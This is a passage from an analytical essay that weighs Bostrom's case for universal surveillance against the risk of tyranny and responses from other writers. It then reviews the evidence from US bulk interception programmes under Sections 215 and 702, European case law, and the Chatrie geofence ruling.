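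The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime virtually impossible. No institution can reliably solve global problems when states' vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

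How much harm a small group could do depends on the technology. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom also describes dangers that come from governments or whole populations, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or much worse global warming. Watching individuals does little to prevent a first strike, and it isn't essential for limiting warming because states can hold polluters accountable after they emit. Stronger control at home might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. The case for watching everyone therefore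 depends on the danger from technologies that one person or a small group could use.

### Why Bostrom turns to preventive policing

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Ending all research would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other scientists can rediscover the idea, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

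Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use a black ball to devastate civilisation would prevent disaster in only 5–10% of cases. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one malicious user, hundreds, or many thousands. Halving the group helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely and the uncertainty covers three to six of them, the chance of this is 5–10%, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

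The remaining option is interception, which would require states to monitor people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. If a germ could kill billions, every state would have to do this, because an attacker would need only one unmonitored country. Bostrom compares a country that refused on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore pairs preventive policing with a global authority able to compel reluctant governments. He adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a dominant superpower could play that role and would not need to rely only on "fully legitimate means". His argument is about what would be effective, and people might still have good reason to reject it.

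### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom names his imagined system after the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Wearers may remove it only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how a government might use such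 a system.

The tag would make most other monitoring of AI use unnecessary. It would capture whatever the wearer typed and saw on the screen, so people couldn't hide their AI use through encryption or by running an open-weight model on a private computer.

Bostrom's design includes some safeguards. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. In a variant that Bostrom describes in a note, the system sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. That would be a form of independent authorisation, which the main version lacks. In the main version, a flag from the software is enough for an officer to review a wearer's feed, and Bostrom describes no judge who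 approves this and no way for the wearer to challenge it.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price for the whole service, and he does not break it down. Labour could be a large part of it. If the software flagged each wearer once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each alert, the system would need about 740,000 full-time officers. Bostrom still expects the system to save money at that price, because it would also prevent ordinary crime. This saving depends on function creep, since it would come from using a system that people had accepted to prevent mass killing against ordinary crime as well.

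A further problem is that plotters would be rare, so even a very accurate system could flag far more innocent people than plotters. Bostrom expects that after an attacker had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, a system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would reach that ratio, putting 800,000 innocent people in prison. Bostrom suggests in a note that governments could instead make only the people on a long list of suspects wear the tags.

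### What Bostrom recommends and what he does not

Bostrom concludes only that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he does not recommend building the panopticon. The likelier his hypothesis is, the more weight he gives this reason, so that doubling the probability would roughly double the weight. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and he gives no verdict on the overall balance.

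In practice, he suggests starting with smaller measures. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, tighten know-your-customer checks on biotechnology suppliers, and require background checks for staff in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. These measures resemble Mill's register of poisons more than the freedom tag.

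Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might give the world only hours or days of warning and a reliable system would take years to build. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, but replies that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. He also thinks that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Pettit and Skinner would object that people lose freedom as soon as such a system is ready, even if nobody turns it on.

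Many readers have mistaken Bostrom's panopticon for a policy proposal. One reader of the working paper predicted this in an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and urged Bostrom to reconsider the passage. After Bostrom gave a TED talk on the subject, Oxford's student newspaper published an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, called the plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", then conceded to a commenter that this wording was sloppy.

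Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion, because a reader in government could easily take what he wrote as encouragement. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In his conclusion, he advises anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general solution.

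### Weighing attacks against tyranny

Surveillance on this scale makes sense only if it removes more danger than it creates. An invented example shows how to compare the two. Suppose that one million people have the ability to attempt a devastating attack, that one in a million of them is willing in any given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. On average there is one attempt a year. The chance of at least one success in a year is

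1 − (1 − 0.000001 × 0.1)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

and the chance over 30 years is about 95%.

Now suppose that monitoring stops 90% of attempts. The yearly risk falls to about 1% and the 30-year risk to 26%. But the monitoring system also adds some risk that a government or faction will use it to impose a lasting tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, monitoring is worthwhile only while

added yearly risk of tyranny < share of attempts stopped × yearly risk of attack

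The limit in this case is 0.9 × 9.5%, or roughly 9 percentage points a year. A system that only just met this limit would not reduce the overall risk, because people would still face a 95% chance of disaster over 30 years, usually in the form of tyranny.

The limit falls in proportion to the danger. If the risk of attack is a hundred times smaller, monitoring may add no more than 0.09 percentage points a year, or about one chance in 1,100. Milder precautions also lower the limit. If checks on DNA buyers and laboratory staff already stop 80% of attempts, the benefit of universal surveillance is limited to the attempts it stops among the remaining 20%.

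| Situation | Yearly risk of attack without the system | Risk over 30 years | Yearly risk with the system | Most tyranny risk it may add per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5% | 95% | 1.0% | 8.6 points |
| Milder precautions already stop 80% of attempts | 2.0% | 45% | 0.2% | 1.8 points |
| Attack risk a hundred times smaller | 0.1% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.09 points |

If tyranny is twice as bad as the attack, the limits in the last column halve. That may be the better assumption for an attack at Bostrom's threshold, because a world that had lost 15% of its people could recover, while a tyranny with near-perfect surveillance might never end. If the attack would kill everyone, the limits should be higher. The example also leaves out drawbacks that are certain, including the expense, the lost privacy and the harm to people whom the system wrongly accuses. Counting them would lower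 every limit.

Most of the inputs have little or no supporting evidence. Bostrom offers no data for his one-in-a-million figure. He points to Al-Qaeda and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons, which shows that such people exist, but two groups are too few to estimate how many appear each year.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides a little more evidence about ability. But its tasks are only part of making a weapon, and the trial did not measure how many people could make one that kills 15% of humanity.

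If the yearly risk of a devastating attack had been 9.5% for the past 30 years, the world would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding one. No such attack happened, so the example probably does not describe the recent past, though it could describe a future in which such attacks are easier.

Nobody has tested a system like the panopticon, so the 90% is a guess. Nobody can reliably estimate the added risk of tyranny either. A government therefore cannot use the calculation to decide whether to build the system. But the calculation does show that an advocate would have to establish that a large risk of attack remains after milder precautions, and that the monitoring system would remove most of that risk.

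### Huemer's reluctant version

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He describes the case for an intrusive state as an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer, and he asks his readers to help him answer it. In July 2026 he was still publishing essays on how a society could have law and defence without a government.

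He argues that if humanity lasts another million years at about its present size, some 100 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He adds that technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always use it for bad ends. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything for little money, and among eight billion people, somebody will want to.

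Huemer considers two solutions that would preserve freedom. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but he doubts they could identify all of them in advance. People could build defences, but he thinks attack is usually cheaper. He cites US defense secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles, because a missile cost less than the means to stop it. The third option is to watch everyone at all times, so that others can step in when someone starts trying to destroy the world. Huemer insists that this would have to include government officials. He leaves a fourth option blank for a better idea.

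Some readers objected that states have killed far more people than lone criminals have. Huemer replied that humanity would almost certainly be gone within a year if any individual could destroy it, but would last far longer if only the largest governments could. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so a large group is unlikely to choose extinction, but one person in eight billion might. This argument reverses Locke's view that a ruler is more dangerous than scattered individuals. It works for extinction, which almost no ruler wants, but much less well for massacre or lasting oppression, which rulers have often chosen.

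Another reader suggested monitoring dangerous devices instead of people, with software that would raise an alarm or shut a machine down. Huemer expected that people would disable it. But people could also try to disable a freedom tag, so his objection applies to his own third option too. A third reader pointed out that if tyranny made life half as good, it would be as bad as losing half of those 100 trillion lives. The size of the future therefore strengthens both sides of the argument, since a tyranny that lasted a million years would also affect everyone who lived under it.

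Huemer also gives no date for when one person could destroy everything, and he says he doesn't know how that would happen. Another commenter noted that a technology probably would not go from harmless to world-ending overnight, and that smaller disasters would come first. If so, a society could wait for better evidence before giving up its privacy. Bostrom answers that a warning might come too late to build a surveillance system.

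### How many people would do it

One objection to both philosophers is that very few people want mass death for its own sake. Most terrorists use violence for a political purpose, so governments can sometimes bargain with them, and an attack that killed their own supporters would defeat that purpose. People who want to end the world are rarer still, and only some of them have the skill to try. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a 2018 response to the working paper, Robin Hanson also doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable.

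Bostrom can grant that such people are extremely rare, because for the worst technologies one is enough, and he expects a first attack to give others the idea. But his argument then depends heavily on how easy the technology is to use. If an attack takes a team of specialists, they must recruit and trust one another, and any of them may talk, so ordinary targeted monitoring has a chance of catching them.

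Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises some of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Monitoring that drifts towards totalitarianism could produce more people like her, which would then seem to justify more monitoring.

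In the worked example, monitoring that stopped 90% of attempts would have to multiply the number of would-be attackers by ten to cancel its own benefit. If it stopped only half, doubling their number would be enough. A novel cannot show which case is closer to the truth, and Ćirković calls for research on the question. He also proposes helping people to leave extreme movements. In the example, halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the 30-year risk from 95% to 78%, which is worthwhile but still leaves the risk high.

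### Thought, trust and a single controller

Bostrom concedes that people who believe everything is on the record may become more guarded and "blandly conventional". People often try out new or unpopular ideas in private before they defend them in public, and a society that discouraged this would find it harder to correct its mistakes, including mistakes about the surveillance itself. Surveillance might also drive scientists away from research that protects people. A biologist developing a vaccine handles many of the same materials as someone making a bioweapon, so the software would flag her often, and she might choose a field where it would flag her less.

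In reply, Bostrom suggests that less crime would lead people to trust strangers more and to cooperate in ways that fear now prevents. This is possible, but people who behave well because a camera is recording them have not shown that others could trust them without it. Evidence from ordinary policing can't settle whether universal surveillance would increase or reduce trust overall, because no society has recorded everyone all the time.

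A world with one monitoring system would also have a single point of failure. Anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a strong reason to join the monitors or break into their computers. Bostrom admits that if one faction captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, since nobody could try an alternative. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that whoever claims to protect "humanity" also gets to define it and to choose the means. They fear that a "global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy would end up doing the protecting. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy for an existential threat does more harm than good.

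Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, who proposes harsher measures only as the threat grows. This answers the charge that Bostrom wants a panopticon now, but the worry about power remains, because the body running the system would also know the most about the threat, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it was exaggerating.

Bostrom responds by proposing to divide control, so that the system works only with the permission of several independent bodies and shows each official only what the job requires. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), sees some hope in this. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency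 seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But he observed this restraint in organisations that courts, competitors and journalists could challenge. A world authority would have fewer rivals and could put journalists under surveillance.

### Defences and a map of dangerous technology

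Ćirković proposes intervening before dangerous technologies are invented. Technologies build on one another, so invention is less random than Bostrom treats it, and researchers could map which discoveries lead to which, like the technology trees in strategy games. Governments could use the map to see where the black balls probably lie, then steer research away from them or control a few key steps. Planners already use related methods for single industries such as aerospace, though Ćirković acknowledges that a complete map is a long way off.

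Nielsen argues that the map might miss some dangers, because a danger can stay invisible until the research that makes it usable. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and a planet-wide blaze would seem absurd until somebody understood the chemistry. After that, anyone could start one. Nielsen has not checked the details of this example. A map would also be useful to attackers. Nielsen recalls that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor knew of a way to make a bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. The most valuable parts of Ćirković's map would need the same secrecy, but Bostrom himself argues that such secrets do not last.

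Defensive technology avoids part of this problem, because a defence can work against threats that nobody has foreseen. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would help against many germs, whether engineered or natural, so they are worth buying even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. Bostrom supports speeding up such protections relative to dangerous technologies, but he doubts that this is enough where attack keeps a permanent advantage. Huemer's missiles are an example, though the balance between attack and defence varies by field. A software company can send every customer the same fix for a flaw at almost no cost, while a city can do little to protect itself from a nuclear explosion.

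Nielsen observes that no ordinary test can settle whether the world is vulnerable, because the hypothesis covers every technology that people might ever invent. Governments will therefore have to act without knowing. Defences and checks on a few dangerous materials are useful whether or not the world is vulnerable, and a government can add to them if they prove inadequate. A worldwide surveillance system would be much harder to undo, because the people running the surveillance would be best placed to keep it going.

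## Bulk interception of communications: what two decades of practice showed

Several governments have intercepted communications in bulk for more than twenty years, mostly to find terrorists and spies, though none has built anything like Bostrom's panopticon. Their record can be used to test two claims that supporters of monitoring AI use also make: that watching many people prevents attacks, and that rules can restrain those who do the watching. The most evidence is available about the United States, because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked details of its programmes in 2013 and the government then declassified much more.

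### Section 215: everybody's phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, described how the collection worked:

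1. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges sit in secret, ordered certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records every day. A record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but nothing that anyone said.
2. The NSA kept the records in a central database for five years.
3. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism.
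4. The search returned every number in contact with the first one, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those.

The third round of contacts made each search very large. If every number has 75 contacts that the search has not already reached, one search takes in 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. On that assumption, the Board estimated that the roughly 300 searches the NSA approved in a year would gather the records of more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could then look through those results without having to show any new grounds for suspicion.

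The requirement of suspicion also failed for nearly three years. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had the necessary approval. The NSA had applied the rule only to searches of stored records, not to software that checked new records as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The Board found no bad faith in this or other violations and attributed them to the programme's technical complexity and vast scope.

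In January 2014 the Board concluded that the NSA's phone records programme lacked a legal basis. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and treating every American's calls as "relevant" would have left that word with no limiting effect. Section 215 also allowed only the FBI to collect records, and it did not provide for daily delivery of new ones. Congress had twice renewed the section while the programme was running, but the Board did not count this as approval, because the public could not have learned from the text what the government was doing. Two of the five members rejected these conclusions, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

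Judges had repeatedly approved the programme, which seems to be the independent authorisation that Locke's argument calls for, but they heard only from the government. Former members of the court told the Board that they were comfortable with this when deciding whether to wiretap one suspect. They said they would have made better decisions about a new programme covering millions of people if someone had argued the other side.

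### Section 702: foreign targets and the Americans who write to them

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, covers the contents of e-mails, calls and messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, insists that it does not permit bulk collection, because an analyst must select each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

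1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the surveillance court. These name the kinds of intelligence that the agencies want, such as information on terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and contain rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it.
2. The court approves or rejects the certifications and rules for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
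3. An analyst at the NSA or FBI picks an e-mail address or phone number and records why its user is probably a foreigner abroad who has, or will receive or communicate, foreign intelligence. The user need not be suspected of any crime.
4. The government directs an American company to hand over that user's communications, including those with people in the United States.
5. Analysts at four agencies can search the data that their own agency holds. They may search for an American by name if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

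No judge has to approve that last step. The NSA's own lawyers approve its searches of message contents. An FBI agent must write down a reason for the search and get permission from a supervisor or FBI attorney, and the Justice Department audits the search within 180 days.

Section 702 therefore falls between targeted and bulk monitoring. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under it in 2025, compared with 606 under the older parts of the Act, which require the court to find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Americans in contact with a Section 702 target are in the database even though no one suspected or chose them. For them, the important decision is whether an analyst searches the database for their name.

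### Did the programmes prevent attacks?

After the Snowden leaks, officials said the two programmes had together contributed to 54 counterterrorism successes. Only 12 of these involved the phone records. The Board examined those cases, received classified briefings, and asked what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have found by other means. It could not identify "a single instance" in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

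In seven years, the programme arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise the records mostly provided extra leads on known suspects, duplicating the FBI's own work, or helped officials rule out an American connection to a foreign plot. The Board accepted that ruling out such connections saves investigators' time but doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records.

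Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each number it used to start a search. The new program did little better. In 2020, after the NSA had shut it down, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI had not obtained elsewhere.

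In July 2014 the Board reached a very different conclusion about Section 702, finding the core of the programme lawful and valuable. But it thought some features, including searches for Americans' communications, brought the programme close to the limit of what the Constitution allows. The members again reviewed classified cases. In about 20, Section 702 had supported an existing investigation, and in about 30 it had provided the first sign of an unknown plot or terrorist. Roughly 40 cases concerned only foreign countries, and about 15 had some link to the United States.

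The best-known case is that of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the e-mail address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it asking urgently for help making explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified Zazi and stopped the attack. Investigators did not need to monitor everyone's e-mail, because they already knew of one dangerous person and a message to his inbox disclosed the plot. Searches of phone records start from a similar suspicion but show only that two numbers were in contact.

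The case reviews are much better evidence than officials' general assurances, several of which the House Intelligence Committee (2023) collected when arguing to renew Section 702. But the agencies supplied the cases, and nobody can rerun an investigation without the intercepted message to see whether it would have failed. Another common argument is that the programme contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, a government figure that McDaniel (2026) repeats in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That figure measures how much the agencies use the programme, and they would use a convenient source heavily even if they had others.

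When the Board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, all five members still considered it valuable, The Washington Times (2023) reported. They were less impressed by searches for Americans. The FBI "struggled" to give examples of the unique value of such searches in criminal investigations, according to passages from the Board's report collected by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for surveillance reform. The strongest evidence for Section 702 therefore concerns reading foreign targets' messages, and it does not automatically justify the searches that most threaten Americans' privacy.

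### Searches for Americans, and what reform did to them

Congress had created the power to collect foreign intelligence, but the surveillance court found in 2022 that the FBI had broken the search rules more than 278,000 times over about two years. Agents had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and crime victims. One agent ran a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had enough connection to foreign activity to justify it. In the Board's 2023 report, the improper searches related to civil unrest alone numbered in the tens of thousands.

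Government auditors discovered most of these violations and reported them to the court, so oversight worked to some extent, but it was slow and the court's response was mild. Pollens-Dempsey (2024), summarising the court's 2023 decision, notes continuing errors in how the FBI recorded searches for Americans and an undercount of searches made only to find evidence of crime. The court imposed more reporting duties and approved the programme for another year.

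Changes in the FBI's software and procedures had a larger effect. Before 2021, agents' searches of the FBI's systems included Section 702 data by default. That year, the FBI began requiring agents to opt in to searching that data and to get lawyers' approval for large batch searches. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 wrote such rules into law, required approval for every search using an American's details, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

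The FBI made nearly three million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, a total inflated by batches of possible hacking victims, and 119,383 the following year. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports a further 94% fall by 2025. ODNI's figures since 2023 are below. The FBI's years run from December to November.

| Year | Foreign targets | Search terms for Americans: FBI | Search terms for Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
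|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

These are counts of distinct search terms, so one person with three e-mail addresses can appear three times, and a term that agents use repeatedly counts once. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50, which inflates its total. But Goitein (2026) warned Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher. The FBI did not explain the 34% rise in 2025, according to The Record, and ODNI calls it a slight increase.

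The fall is very large, even allowing for errors. Either most of the earlier searches were unnecessary, or the FBI now misses intelligence that it used to find. The first explanation seems more likely, because the government still describes Section 702 as indispensable and has not publicly blamed the new rules for a missed attack. Of the 2025 search terms, the FBI said that 3,934 belonged to subjects of its investigations and that it used 786 mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a hacker's victim.

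There is also some evidence about function creep, the extension of powers beyond their original purpose. ODNI reports that the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American on the basis of Section 702 data in 2023, 2024 or 2025. But the 2024 law that restricted searches also widened the programme by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court rejected the first drugs certification in February 2025 because the rules protecting Americans were not explicit enough, then approved a corrected version in April. Congress changed the programme's purpose openly, which is more legitimate than letting it drift in secret, but people already in the database had no chance to object before the change.

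### The dispute over warrants

The most important safeguard that Congress has not adopted is a requirement that agencies get a court's approval before searching collected communications for information about an American. A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended this in 2023. Two members opposed the recommendation and refused to sign the report. In April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

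*Section 702*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority without one. The surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search of this data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Opponents of a warrant add that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, before they can show probable cause, and that a delay could leave a hospital unaware that foreign hackers are inside its network.

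The tax comparison is weak. A taxpayer sends the return to the government knowing that officials will read it, while someone who e-mails a cousin in Karachi does not expect the FBI to get a copy. The government also obtained that copy without a warrant because its target was a foreigner abroad, and that reason no longer applies when an agent searches for the American's messages. A federal trial judge in New York accepted a version of this argument in a decision released in January 2025, finding that warrantless searches for one defendant's communications had violated the Fourth Amendment. The concern about delay is stronger, but an exception for emergencies and for searches that a potential victim consents to would address most of it.

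### Section 702 and the Board in late 2026

Sorell wanted emergency powers to have an expiry date. Section 702 had one and expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, and companies must still obey them. The court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives its final day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

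In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees support renewing it before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insist on major reforms and have long sought a warrant rule. More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding renewal to the annual defence bill without a proper debate, and want limits on government purchases of personal data from brokers. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

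The expiry date thus forced a serious debate that a permanent law would not have. But as the deadline approached, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance after the law expired. If a president could do that, letting the law expire would remove Congress's control over the surveillance without stopping it.

Trust in the people in charge also mattered. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily. The rules on searches had not changed, but legislators who had relied on approval inside the executive branch could see that its value depended on who gave it.

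The Oversight Board, which produced most of the evidence on whether these programmes work, has proved easy to weaken. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and without the quorum it needs to open new inquiries. A judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The Board still published a review that September, but on a much narrower question than whether a secret programme has ever stopped an attack. It found that the agencies had updated their privacy procedures as a 2022 executive order required.

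### Europe's conditions for bulk interception

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a clearer case of bulk interception, in which Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, tapped cables carrying internet traffic and filtered what passed through them. The court divided bulk interception into four stages: intercepting and briefly storing communications, filtering them with search terms known as selectors, examining the results, and keeping or sharing the final product. It held that the intrusion grows with each stage and that safeguards must cover all four, "end to end".

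The court did not forbid bulk interception. It accepted that the technique is vital for discovering unknown threats and declined to require reasonable suspicion about each person, since a system that looks for unknown people could not meet that condition. Instead, it listed eight matters on which it would assess a country's law:

1. The grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception.
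2. The circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications.
3. The procedure for granting approval.
4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material.
5. The precautions for passing it to others.
6. The limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when officials must destroy the material.
7. Supervision by an independent authority with the power to act on violations.
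8. Independent review afterwards, by a body that can also act on what it finds.

The court found three faults in the British system in force when the applicants complained. A government minister approved the warrants, but the court required approval by a body independent of the executive. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. Analysts could use a selector linked to an identifiable person, such as an e-mail address, without prior internal approval. The court ruled that the system violated the right to private life. It also found a violation of freedom of expression because journalists' confidential material had too little protection. By the time of the ruling, Britain had replaced the law with one that requires a judicial commissioner, as well as a minister, to approve each warrant.

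Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought that the court had normalized bulk interception by setting conditions for it, when it should have rejected the practice. He wrote that the judgment had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He would have allowed interception only on reasonable suspicion. Three other judges agreed that Britain had violated the right to private life but considered the safeguards the court required too weak.

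His complaint identifies a real gap, because a state could satisfy all eight conditions on how it intercepts communications with a system that never finds anyone. The Oversight Board had asked for "a strong showing of efficacy" before the government could impose such burdens on the public, and the phone-records programme could not meet that standard. Still, the ruling made a practical difference. A court had to examine the whole system, including the selectors, and a government had to defend it. If the judges had declared all bulk interception unlawful, some states might well have obeyed while others continued in secret, though this is a guess and does not justify the practice.

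### Searching everyone to find one person

American courts have recently faced a smaller version of the same problem in ordinary policing. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police knew only that he had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to search its stored user locations for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data. The police narrowed the list and received more anonymous data on the remaining phones, then narrowed it again and received three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

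Macdonald (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that such warrants "reverse the logic of most investigations". The police normally suspect someone before asking a judge for permission to search that person's property. Here they searched everyone nearby to find a suspect.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. US* that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained location data from Google. The government had relied on the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The majority refused to apply the doctrine to location histories, reasoning that people generate this data by using their phones and do not really share it with Google in the ordinary sense. It also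 rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to matter. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) calls the result "a massive victory for digital privacy".

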